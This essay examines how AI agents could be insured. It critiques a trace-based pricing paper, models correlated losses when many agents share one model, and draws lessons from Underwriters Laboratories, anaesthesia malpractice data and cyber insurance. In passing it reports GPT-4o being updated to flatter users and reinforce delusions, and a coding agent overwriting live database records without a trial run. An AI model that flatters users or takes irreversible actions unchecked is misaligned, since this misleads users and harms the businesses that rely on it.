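Trace-economic underwriting uses the log of an agent's actions, called a trace, to price its risk. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that insurers should price the combination of customer, task and trace. The same database command might be harmless on a test system but ruinous at a bank. The paper proposes insuring only agents with a fixed type of task and limited permissions, because the logs of an agent that may do anything can't be compared with one another.

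Fixed rules score each action from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to reverse. They also score how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent was, when in the task it came, and how clearly the log would show that the agent caused the harm. The action's risk is the first score multiplied by a weighted sum of the other four. Reading a file therefore counts as zero risk, while permanently deleting one counts as highly risky. Zero seems too low for reading, since an agent that reads a confidential file may later reveal it.

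The risk of the whole task is 60% of the average action's risk plus 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth of actions. A further formula turns this into a chance of loss. The expected claim is then:

chance of loss × share attributable to the agent × insurer's share × average payout

The paper's typical coding customer has $35,000 of assets at stake, a deductible of $1,750 and a limit of $28,000. The payout on a $20,000 loss would be $18,250. If the chance of loss is 2%, the attributable share 80% and the insurer's share 90%, the expected claim is about $263.

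The premium adds a charge for bad outcomes:

premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × average of the worst 5% of outcomes + $50

The insurer would use past logs to set the price before a task starts. During the task, it could require a human review before a risky step, based on the log so far.

In the paper's main example, a coding agent repairs a program that reads dates and then converts a company's live database, with $29,200 at stake. Eight of its ten actions score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081 and converting the database scores 0.621, mostly because the agent overwrites live records without a trial run. The published premium is $12,324, but two steps in the calculation look wrong. The riskiest fifth of ten actions is two actions, but the calculation includes only one. And if the agent fails 22% of the time, the worst 5% of outcomes are all failures, so their average loss should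 be at least $29,200.

| Database conversion | As published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the riskiest fifth of actions | 0.621 | 0.351 |
| Chance of loss | 22% | 13% |
| Expected loss | $6,453 | $3,783 |
| Average of the worst 5% of outcomes | $18,327 | $29,200 |
| Premium | $12,324 | $12,782 |

The two errors almost cancel out in the premium but not in the safety rule, which calls for intervention when an action is hard to reverse and its chance of loss exceeds 15%. On the recalculated figures, no one would have stopped the agent from overwriting the database.

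### What the $569 error measures

Xu and colleagues report that their method cuts the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Both figures come from 25,000 simulated tasks. For each task, the simulation drew a hidden chance of failure and multiplied it by an assumed average loss to get the "true" expected loss. It then added random noise to that hidden chance to generate the risk scores in the log. The $569 therefore measures how well the method recovered a number already built into the logs, not how close its prices would come to real claims.

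The $17,700 is also a weak comparison because it comes from charging every customer the same price, which made customers with little at risk overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task. The paper's lowest-risk type of customer has only $2,000 of assets at stake on average and would never buy such a policy.

Results on real logs are much less impressive. The paper tests whether its risk score can pick out failures among 5,000 logs from coding agents. Given one failed task and one successful one, the score ranked the failed one as riskier 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The raw score did so only 55% of the time. According to the paper, the better figure needed only two fitted numbers to convert the score into a probability. But such a conversion can't change the order of the tasks in a way that would explain the gain, so something else must have improved the result.

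The expert audit was also less independent because the expert reviewed 300 logs with suggested labels already filled in, and people tend to accept a plausible answer that is already on the page. The expert left 295 unchanged. The expert fully accepted the reasoning behind the loss in only 54% of cases and partly accepted it in the rest. The paper acknowledges that the audit supports the labels but not the dollar amounts.

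The 72% reduction in the worst losses comes from 1,000 real coding logs. The method would have intervened in 18.8% of tasks and reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses to $3,069. Intervening whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool would have interrupted 25.7% of tasks and left that average at $5,018. A panel of AI reviewers gave about the same protection as the new method but flagged 51.3% of tasks. However, nobody repeated the tasks with a reviewer present. The paper used its own rules to assign the losses and assumed how much loss an intervention would prevent. The result is a good reason to run a real trial, especially for law firms whose insurers expect a person to check everything.

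Even in the simulations, the pricing looks too low for an insurer. With the 0.3 charge for bad outcomes, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in only 23.8% of portfolios. Raising the charge to 1.0 increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

### When is an agent worth using?

The paper's most useful idea, which doesn't depend on these figures, is that a business should automate a task when the expected benefit exceeds the premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. In the database example, paying over $12,000 to insure one conversion would rarely make sense. The paper prices an engineer's review at $80, which would be worth paying if the review prevented even 3% of the recalculated expected loss of $3,783.

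To compare an agent with an employee, the business must also count the employee's mistakes. Suppose an online shop pays $6 in wages to handle each refund request, and an agent can handle one for 50 cents.

| Cost per 1,000 refund requests (invented) | Employee | Agent alone | Agent with large refunds reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $6,000 | $500 | $500 |
| Human review | $0 | $0 | $600 |
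| Premium | $400 | $4,500 | $1,500 |
| Losses the policy does not pay | $200 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Total | $6,600 | $6,500 | $3,100 |

The agent alone passes the test by $100. It saves $5,500 in labour and the $600 that the employee's mistakes cost, but adds $6,000 in premium and uninsured losses. It would fail if the shop didn't count the employee's mistakes. When large refunds are reviewed, the agent passes by $3,500.

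The reviewed agent may still be riskier than the employee. If half of its premium is loading, its expected losses are $1,250, at least twice the employee's. The shop would use it anyway because its labour costs so much less. In a country where the employee cost $2 a request instead of $6, the same agent, with the same premium and mistakes, would fail the test by $500.

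## Many agents, one model: the problem of simultaneous claims

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines grounded planes and many businesses could not open. According to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the outage disrupted one in four Fortune 500 companies, including every airline on the list. An insurer that covered many of these companies faced claims from all of them at once, however carefully it had assessed each one.

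Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that only 10% to 20% of Fortune 500 companies' losses from the outage were insured, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. Fortune (2024) gives two estimates of total insured losses, $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analytics firm CyberCube. All three estimates are rough and were made within about two weeks of the outage. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* reports that Parametrix estimated the cost to air travel as a whole at $860 million. Delta Air Lines put its own cost at $500 million, more than half of that amount.

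Insurers lost relatively little, partly because of their contracts. Large companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss themselves, and their policy limits were low compared with what an outage could cost. The outage was also short, and some cyber policies cover less when an outage isn't caused by an attack. CyberCube said the losses were far below those for which leading insurers hold capital.

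### How a faulty model would differ

A company knows within minutes that its computers have crashed, but a faulty AI agent may keep working without anyone noticing the fault. If a model update made payroll agents misread one tax rule, they could file thousands of wrong returns before the first client received a penalty notice. Those clients could then sue, so the losses would fall under liability policies, whereas the CrowdStrike outage mainly cost companies their own revenue.

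Milder faults of this kind have already happened. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Trout and colleagues use this to show how one provider can change every application built on its model. They also describe a flaw that could have leaked customer data from every agent on Agentforce, a Salesforce product. Security researchers found it, as they have found most such flaws so far. Neither case seems to have caused a wave of insurance claims. Waymo's trouble with closed construction areas was also a fault shared by its whole fleet.

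Trout and colleagues point out that most application developers keep another provider's model ready as a backup. This protects well against an outage but does little against unnoticed wrong answers, because the developer has no reason to switch.

One clear advantage of shared software is that a repair can reach everyone quickly. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers' own use of AI. A large human workforce, such as 10,000 accountants, could not be retrained as quickly.

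### Three providers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Estimates of each company's share differ. Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* gives Anthropic 32% of business usage in 2025, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. Another venture capital firm, a16z, puts OpenAI's share of business spending at about 56%. Spending and usage are different measures, and AI CERTS's *Evolving LLM Market* notes that Menlo invests in Anthropic. The gap between the estimates matters to an insurer because its worst year may depend on how many of its customers use the largest provider.

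### Why selling more policies doesn't help

Insurance works by pooling losses across many customers. If the losses are independent, low losses for some customers offset high losses for others, and the variance of the average loss per policy shrinks towards zero as the insurer sells more policies.

A common fault leaves some variance that never shrinks. Xu and colleagues, who proposed pricing agents from their task logs, state the result without working through the steps, which are short. Suppose the fault occurs in a given year with probability q, and call the gap between the expected loss per policy in a fault year and in a normal year g. With very many policies, individual luck averages out, so the only remaining uncertainty is which kind of year it is. A normal year falls below the long-run average by q × g, and a fault year exceeds it by (1 − q) × g. Weighting the squares of these distances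 by their probabilities gives:

variance = (1 − q) × (qg)² + q × ((1 − q)g)² = q(1 − q)g²

The number of policies doesn't appear in the answer.

In an invented example, every claim costs $20,000. Each human worker has an independent 5% chance of a claim in a year, so the expected loss per worker is $1,000. Each AI agent has an expected loss of $300 from independent claims, plus a 1% chance that a fault in the shared model causes a claim for every agent at once. The shared fault adds $200, for a total of about $500 per agent. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss.

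| Policies sold | People | Agents sharing one model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $436 | $1,975 |
| 10,000 | $44 | $1,960 |
| 1,000,000 | $4 | $1,960 |

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats failures among agents that share a base model as almost perfectly correlated, so a firm should add up its agents' losses instead of averaging them. This is right for a fault the agents share, but probably too strict for everyday mistakes, which also depend on each deployer's data, instructions and safeguards.

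### A safer worker with a higher premium

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, holds enough capital to survive a 1-in-200 year (the threshold European regulators use), and pays investors 8% a year on that capital. Ignoring expenses, its premium is the expected loss plus that 8%.

For human workers, the insurer expects 500 claims, with a standard deviation of about 22. A 1-in-200 year is 2.58 standard deviations above the average, or about 556 claims. Those claims cost $1.12 million more than expected, or $112 per policy. Paying 8% on that $112 adds only $9 to the premium.

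For agents, the common fault occurs once in 100 years on average, so it occurs in a 1-in-200 year. All 10,000 policies then have claims, and the insurer owes $200 million instead of the expected $5 million. To cover the difference, it needs $19,500 of capital per policy, and 8% of that is $1,560.

| Per policy (invented figures) | Expected loss | Loss in a 1-in-200 year | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
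| People | $1,000 | $1,112 | about $1,010 |
| Agents sharing one model | $500 | $20,000 | about $2,060 |
| Same agents, common fault excluded | $300 | $363 | about $305 |

The agents are expected to cause half as much harm as the people but cost twice as much to insure. Part of this difference reflects a risk to victims as well as to investors. If 10,000 people are owed money in the same week, the insurer may go bankrupt, and some of them may never be paid.

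The result also depends on the fault hitting every agent. If it hit only a quarter of them, which is the share of Fortune 500 companies that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted, the agent premium would be about $740, well below the human premium. The two premiums would be equal if the fault hit about 40%.

The probability of the fault matters even more. If it were 0.4% instead of 1%, the fault would be a 1-in-250 event, and an insurer preparing for a 1-in-200 year could ignore it when setting its capital. The premium would fall from $2,060 to about $380, although the insurer would still owe $200 million if the fault occurred. At the same 0.4%, an insurer that held capital for the average loss in the worst 0.5% of years, instead of the smallest loss in those years, would charge about $1,630. A small change in the capital rule, or in a probability that nobody can check, can therefore determine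 whether the agent looks cheaper than the person.

### When people fail together

Human errors are not fully independent either. Accountants may learn the same misreading of a tax rule from a course, and doctors may follow the same bad guideline. After house prices fell in 2008, British mortgage lenders brought many claims against solicitors and surveyors for work done during the boom. The law can also change for everyone at once. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

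Correlated human errors would raise the human premium, but probably not by nearly as much. If there were a 1% chance of a year in which three times as many workers as usual caused claims, the premium would rise from $1,010 to about $1,180. For it to reach the agents' $2,060, nearly two thirds of workers would have to cause a claim in that bad year. That is hard to imagine for people who work in different firms and forget different things, and whose psychologies, as Trout and colleagues put it, "aren't all 'updated' and deployed simultaneously".

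### Excluding or capping the common fault

The insurer's simplest remedy is to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. In the example, this cuts the premium to about $305. The agents are as dangerous as before, but each deployer now bears a 1% chance of a $20,000 loss, or $200 a year on average.

The agents' expected loss is half that of human workers, but depending on one clause in the policy, they could look twice as risky as human workers or less than a third as risky. A deployer with plenty of money should add the $200 to its premium before comparing the agent with a person. A deployer with few assets may leave it out, since it could not pay the loss anyway.

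An exclusion is reasonable if the uninsured loss is small. Most businesses could survive losing $20,000, and it would be wasteful to pay $1,755 more each year to insure a risk worth $200. But if each firm lost $2 million, many deployers would fail in the same year, and their clients would go unpaid.

The insurer could also cap what it pays for any one model fault. With a cap of $20 million across all 10,000 policies, each deployer would receive $2,000 of its $20,000 loss, and the premium would be about $450. Lowering the limit on each policy is less effective because it makes every claim smaller, but all the deployers still claim at the same time.

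Munich Re's aiSure backs performance guarantees that AI companies give their customers, up to a limit on each guarantee. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) notes that regular reports from policyholders could also help Munich Re spot a cluster of failures early. The paper relies on public marketing material, so the actual contracts may differ.

Policies also need to define when many errors count as one claim. Suppose one bad update makes an accounting firm's agent misfile returns for 500 clients, costing each $8,000, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per claim. If the errors are 500 separate claims, each is below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing. If they are one claim for $4 million, the insurer pays the $1 million limit. Courts have struggled with this question, including after September 11, 2001, when billions of dollars depended on whether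 the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify what links the losses, such as a single bad dataset.

### Reinsurance and catastrophe models

A reinsurer can cover a common fault more cheaply by pooling it with unrelated disasters. Suppose it already holds capital for a $1 billion hurricane with a 1% chance of striking each year. Adding the $200 million AI fault, also with a 1% chance, would require almost no extra capital under the 1-in-200 rule, because both would happen in the same year only once in 10,000 years. The reinsurer could cover the fault for little more than its expected cost of $200 per policy.

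This works only while AI is a small part of the reinsurer's business. If the reinsurer covered 50 insurers like this one, whose customers all used the same model, the loss would be $10 billion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* examined 26 insurance products and policy clauses and found none that publicly offered to cover a model failure across many policyholders.

Investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a specified disaster happens. For hurricanes, the trigger can be a measured wind speed. AI has no accepted equivalent. A model's withdrawal would be an unreliable trigger, since a provider might withdraw a model when hardly anyone has lost money, as with GPT-4o, or leave a damaging one running for months. A government backstop might cover losses too large for private capital, but no AI disaster has yet created much pressure for one.

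Insurers need a catastrophe model to price any of this cover. For hurricanes, such a model simulates thousands of storms and estimates the damage to each insured building. A catastrophe model for AI would simulate events such as a bad update, a cloud outage or an attack that spreads between agents. It would then estimate the loss on each policy based on which AI model the deployer uses and what its agents are allowed to do.

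Lloyd's has scenarios for the failure of a large cloud provider, but Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, cloud companies or tools. They want scenarios with estimates of the losses in a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 year. They estimate that at most fifty people in the world work full-time on failures that arise when many agents interact. They think the risk of simultaneous losses is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but they expect that to change quickly.

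An insurer won't be able to tell from claims history how likely a shared fault is. It would need about 300 years without one to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 1%. A catastrophe model could still show which fault would cost the insurer most, and tests could show how many agents a given fault would affect.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Spreading policies across several models would help a lot if the models failed independently. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from researchers who gave many models the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match one third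 of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

Random choice is a weak baseline for judging how often models make the same mistakes, since people taking an exam also fall for the same tempting answers. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. An insurer comparing agents with staff would want to know how often human professionals make the same mistakes as each other.

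Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4

Three models from three companies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models that anyone can download, but the small models were right just two thirds of the time or so.

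Comparing models in pairs can also understate the chance that all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs. With only 17 such problems, a few wrong answer keys could explain part of the gap. Still, an insurer that built its catastrophe model from pairwise correlations might hold too little capital for the worst case.

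Tests in medicine and law also suggest that different models make the same mistakes. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven AI systems 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed 11 of them. For one patient who needed conservative care, six of the seven chose the same surgery. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. A deployer that has a second model check the first may therefore get less protection than it expects.

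However, models that make the same mistake on a test will not necessarily cause claims at the same time. If every model misreads the same rare contract clause, but the clause turns up in different firms' contracts at different times, the insurer receives claims at a steady rate and can price them. The claims arrive together only if many agents face the same hard question at once, for example because of a new tax rule or an attack that works on every model. None of these tests measures how often that happens.

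### Could insurers reward diversity?

The next table uses the same 10,000 hypothetical agents. Each model again has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that makes all of its agents claim. The faults are independent in every row except the last.

| Models behind the agents | Premium |
|---|---|
| One model | about $2,060 |
| Largest model has 56% of agents | about $1,370 |
| Three models with equal shares | about $1,010 |
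| Largest model has 32% of agents | about $990 |
| Three equal shares, but 60% of each model's faults hit all three | about $2,060 |

With three independent models, insuring the agents costs about the same as insuring people. If the models share most of their faults, using three saves nothing, because the chance that all three fail together is 0.6%, more than 1 in 200.

An insurer could pass the saving on to the customers who create it. Where 56% of agents use one model and faults are independent, that model determines how much capital the insurer needs. If the insurer priced each customer by its contribution to losses in a 1-in-200 year, it would charge about $2,060 for agents on the dominant model and $480 for the rest. The difference would give customers a strong incentive to switch, but the incentive would weaken as they moved and the shares evened out.

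The discount would reward deployers for using a less popular model even if it were less safe. If such a model caused twice as many ordinary claims, its premium would still be only about $780. Deployers would save money by switching to it, and more of their clients would be harmed in a normal year. But diversity doesn't require worse models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses earlier research showing that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases. An insurer could therefore require a minimum test score for the discount.

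An insurer would also have to know which model each agent uses. Many businesses buy finished products from vendors, and two vendors may build on the same model. Kim and colleagues found one Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. An insurer going by company names would have counted the two models as separate risks.

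Many large companies already use several models. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of chief information officers in one survey had three or more model families in testing or production. A company that uses one model for coding and another for customer service has split its potential losses between them, but neither agent has a backup. The split helps the insurer only if the two models don't fail at the same time.

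Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) made a related suggestion after the CrowdStrike outage, advising insurers to cover industries that rely on different service providers. An insurer can diversify across AI models in the same way, without asking any customer to change models, by limiting how much business it accepts from users of each one. But the customers it turns away will probably go to another insurer, and both insurers may buy cover from the same reinsurer. The reinsurer is better placed to set such limits because it sees more of the market.

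A cheaper approach might be to stagger updates. Suppose an insurer required its 10,000 deployers to adopt each new model version in ten equal groups, a week apart. If someone noticed a bad update within the first week, it would affect only a tenth of the agents, and the premium in the example would be about $480. Deployers could keep using the best model available, and the insurer would need to check only version numbers and dates. Staggering wouldn't help with a fault that took months to notice, or with an attack on a weakness that every version shared. It could also delay urgent security fixes, so the insurer would have to exempt those.

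## Standards insurers helped set before: electrical goods, anaesthesia and cyber security

An insurer that told its customers when to update their software would be doing part of a regulator's job, and insurers have done such work before. They founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to test electrical goods, and in the 1980s they opened their malpractice files to anaesthetists who wanted to know why patients were dying. Trout and colleagues and AIUC-1's backers all cite these two cases as models for AI. Trout and colleagues treat cyber insurance largely as a warning. The evidence that safety improved varies a good deal among the three fields.

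### Two views of what insurers can do

In their Cato Institute article, Ben-Shahar and Logue argue for insurers as regulators because insurers have better data, face competition and have money at stake. They point out that an insurer loses profit when it misjudges a hazard, while a regulatory agency does not pay for the harm its mistakes cause. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer gains from every loss the customer avoids.

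Insurers can also pay for safety measures that individuals would neglect. The article's example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, a benefit owners don't consider, so they buy fewer than would be best for everyone. Insurers cover many cars and gain from this wider deterrence, and they often gave owners a 20% discount for installing a LoJack.

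The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that measures such as deductibles and inspections mostly offset moral hazard, restoring care that people stopped taking because they were insured. To count as regulation, insurance would have to reduce losses below what they would have been without it. Trout calls such a reduction a "net regulatory effect".

Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers have much reason to go that far. First, prevention helps rivals. Suppose an insurer with a tenth of the market spends $1 million on finding a precaution that saves all insurers $5 million a year. Its own claims fall by only $500,000 a year, and the rest of the savings go to rivals who paid nothing. Second, lower losses reduce premiums. An insurer that earns 5% on $100 million of premiums makes $5 million. If losses and premiums both halve, it makes $2.5 million unless cheaper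 cover attracts new customers. Finally, an insurer that insists on an expensive precaution may lose business to one that doesn't.

### Electrical goods: who paid for the tests

In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair, where miles of untried wiring ran close to walls of plaster and jute. According to UL's *Engineering Progress* (2019), they brought in William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and insured the fair at least partly because of his inspections. Merrill had already asked his employer, an association of Boston insurers, to set up a testing system, but it had refused.

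After the fair, two regional insurers' groups gave him modest support. He ran his first test on March 24, 1894, with $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. The next year his team ran 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

The best evidence on who funded Underwriters' Laboratories (UL) comes from a tax dispute. The National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, put in about $300,000 at the start, as the United States Board of Tax Appeals found in *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1942). By 1937 almost all of UL's income, some $1.82 million before refunds, came from manufacturers. The insurers could levy dues on themselves but never needed to. They still controlled UL, because 13 of its 15 trustees were officers of fire insurance companies. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1943) called UL's work "science for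 the sake of business" and refused it a tax exemption as a charitable or scientific body.

This arrangement largely solved the problem that one insurer's spending would also help its rivals. The insurers shared the startup costs through their association, which had 198 members by the time of the tax case, and manufacturers then paid the running costs.

It also meant that UL depended on fees from the companies it judged, which is what critics complain about with AIUC-1. But manufacturers owed the fee whether they passed or failed, and in UL's early decades only about half of products passed. That is fairly good evidence that UL wasn't selling its approval. The trustees also came from companies that would pay for the fires if UL approved a bad switch.

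### What a UL listing was worth

UL sent about 250 subscribers a card describing each product that passed, and reported failures only to the manufacturer. The main insurers' boards and inspection bureaus kept cabinets of these cards. A UL pamphlet, which the tax board quoted, said that most American underwriters "either accept or require listing". The pamphlet was marketing, and it doesn't give the number of underwriters that required listing.

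Other insurers used similar lists. In 1899 the Factory Mutual Fire Insurance Companies, which insured mills, told their members not to use fittings missing from the companies' own list, which was separate from UL's, without special approval. Dealers also came to care about approval. By one account, bidders at a Brooklyn auction in 1922 paid $10 a hundred for electrical receptacles they believed were approved. When the buyer found out they weren't, the auctioneer put them up again and could get only $4.

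Insurers also helped write the rules for installing electrical equipment. The National Board of Fire Underwriters issued the 1897 edition of its *National Electrical Code* as the insurers' own rules, but architects, electrical engineers and others had agreed the text at a joint conference. In 1914 UL, the National Board and the National Fire Protection Association divided the work, and UL alone judged whether a device was suitable. The association built UL's test results into its codes, and governments later wrote such requirements into law. After that, an insurer could not win customers by waiving the standard, because a building inspector would still enforce it.

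Merrill did not think that testing one sample was enough. In a 1914 speech that Schulte (2012) reprints in *Fire Protection History-Part 91*, he said that 60% of UL's work was done outside its laboratories. Inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, daily if necessary, and put labels only on goods that matched the approved sample. For some industries, UL also retested articles that had been in use for months or years. One manufacturer with a dozen plants thought the visits unnecessary until UL found that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. A developer that changes an AI agent after certification creates the same problem as a factory that changes an approved switch, and developers make such changes more often.

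### Did UL reduce fires?

Total fire losses don't show that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) reduced the damage from fires. By 1922 annual American fire losses had grown more than tenfold since 1865, while the population had only tripled. But the country had also filled up with wiring, gasoline and expensive buildings, so losses might have been far worse without UL. Settling the question would require comparing the number of fires per thousand UL-listed appliances with the number per thousand unlisted ones, and the record doesn't contain that comparison.

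The tax board accepted that UL's work had lowered fire insurance rates, and reasoned that lower rates had "undoubtedly" brought insurers more business. If so, the fear of shrinking premiums was misplaced, at least in a growing market. But the board was deciding whether insurers benefited from UL's work, and did not measure how much cover they sold because of it.

Trout expects insurers to improve safety less for products than for other risks, because customers already punish companies that sell dangerous goods. UL looks like an exception, but his theory helps to explain it. A buyer in 1900 could not tell whether a switch would overheat, and a fire could spread to neighbours who had not bought the switch.

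UL also made a serious mistake with asbestos. The first product it tested was an asbestos paper, which proved fireproof but failed as an insulator. UL admits that it and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos saved people from fires but killed others who breathed it in. Fire insurers had no financial reason to look for lung disease, since the harm would fall on other people.

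### Anaesthesia: doctors read the insurers' files

In the early 1980s anaesthetists were among the more expensive American doctors to insure, and a 1982 ABC television documentary warned that thousands of patients a year would die or suffer brain damage under anaesthetic. A few years later the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project. Practising anaesthetists went to malpractice insurers' offices, read the files of closed claims and recorded on a standard form what had gone wrong in each case, which monitors the doctor had used, how badly the patient was hurt and what the insurer had paid.

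Pooling mattered because these injuries were rare. A hospital might go years without one, but the insurers together had hundreds of files, many with medical records and expert opinions that the public never saw.

Tinker, Dull, Caplan and colleagues (1989), in *Role of Monitoring Devices in Prevention of Anesthetic Mishaps*, analysed 1,175 of these claims from 17 insurers. The reviewers judged that extra monitoring could have prevented 31.5% of the injuries. They thought that a pulse oximeter and a capnograph, used together, could have prevented 93% of those. A pulse oximeter clips to a finger and measures oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which quickly reveals a breathing tube in the gullet instead of the windpipe. Injuries that monitoring could have prevented cost the insurers 11 times as much as the others, so insurers had a strong reason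 to want the monitors used.

The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which probably made the injuries look more preventable than they were. Three of the project's researchers, Caplan, Posner and Cheney, tested for this kind of bias in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991). They gave 112 anaesthetists case histories that were identical except for the severity of the injury. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

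### Why anaesthesia became safer

The timing makes it hard to credit the Closed Claims Project alone. Harvard's teaching hospitals adopted monitoring rules in 1985, after their jointly owned insurer became worried about anaesthesia claims. The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national standards in 1986, three years before the study by Tinker and colleagues. The study did come in time to support the society's decision to require pulse oximetry from 1990.

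Eichhorn (1989), in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring*, compared serious accidents at Harvard's hospitals before and after its monitoring rules. Among relatively healthy patients, there were 10 in 757,000 anaesthetics before the change and one in 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by more than two thirds, but at the old rate the later period would have had only about three accidents, so a drop to one could easily have been luck.

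Moller, Johannessen, Espersen and colleagues (1993), in *Randomized Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry in 20,802 Patients*, randomly assigned Danish surgical patients to care with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff with oximeters detected low oxygen 19 times as often, but complications and deaths did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial was too small to test the effect on deaths from anaesthesia itself. If anaesthesia killed 1 patient in 5,000, each group would have had about two such deaths.

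The project's later data are weaker evidence that the monitors helped. *Trends in Anesthesia-related Death and Brain Damage* (Cheney, Posner, Lee and colleagues, 2006) covers claims for injuries between 1975 and 2000. The odds that a claim involved death or permanent brain damage fell by about 5% a year. This decline did not speed up when the share of cases in which doctors had used both kinds of monitor rose from 6% in 1985 to 70% in 1989. Breathing problems did become a less common cause of these injuries, as one would expect if the monitors worked. Better drugs, training and techniques probably explain much of the rest of the decline.

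Nobody is sure how far deaths from anaesthesia fell. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (1999) reported a drop from 2 deaths per 10,000 anaesthetics in the early 1980s to about 1 per 200,000 or 300,000. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia Safety*, examined hospital records and put the rate at about 1 in 13,000. Anaesthesia became at least 40 times safer on the first estimate, but less than three times safer on the second. The two estimates were based on different patients and different definitions of an anaesthetic death. Anaesthetists' malpractice premiums fell by roughly a third after inflation between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, which fits a real improvement in safety but doesn't show how large it was.

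In this case the insurers supplied the data and the doctors did most of the regulating. Their society analysed the files and wrote the standards, and any doctor who ignored the standards would have had trouble defending a lawsuit. Doctors' ownership of many insurers probably helped too. They had founded many malpractice insurers in the 1970s, when commercial companies withdrew, and an insurer owned by its customers has less reason to mind if premiums shrink. Trout makes a similar point about AI developers when he recommends a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (one owned by its policyholders).

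### Cyber insurance before and after ransomware

Cyber insurers had money at stake, but for years they asked little of their customers. Claims and legal costs on standalone American cyber policies averaged 42% of premiums from 2015 to 2019, according to Fitch Ratings. Those profits attracted competitors, and the competition kept premiums low.

Romanosky, Ablon, Kuehn and colleagues (2019), in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, read more than 200 policies and rate filings that insurers had submitted to state regulators. (Romanosky also co-wrote Trout and colleagues' report.) Insurers usually started from a company's revenue or assets, and some then adjusted the price based on its answers about security. Others charged small businesses a flat rate. In their questionnaires, insurers paid surprisingly little attention to the company's technology.

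Then claims surged for ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Claims and legal costs rose to 73% of premiums in 2020 and were still 65% in 2021. Insurers raised prices, and the broker Marsh reported that American clients renewing in the last quarter of 2021 paid 130% more than a year earlier. Insurers also limited what they would pay for ransomware and began to insist on precautions such as offline backups and multi-factor authentication, which requires a code or device as well as a password. Claims and legal costs fell to 43% of premiums in 2022.

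Higher prices could explain all of this fall, even though it looks like a success for the new conditions. If claims per policy had stayed the same and the average premium had risen by 50%, a ratio of 65% would have fallen to 43% without any improvement in security. The analytics company Chainalysis estimated that total ransom payments also fell by about 40% in 2022, before passing $1 billion in 2023.

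### Did the required controls work?

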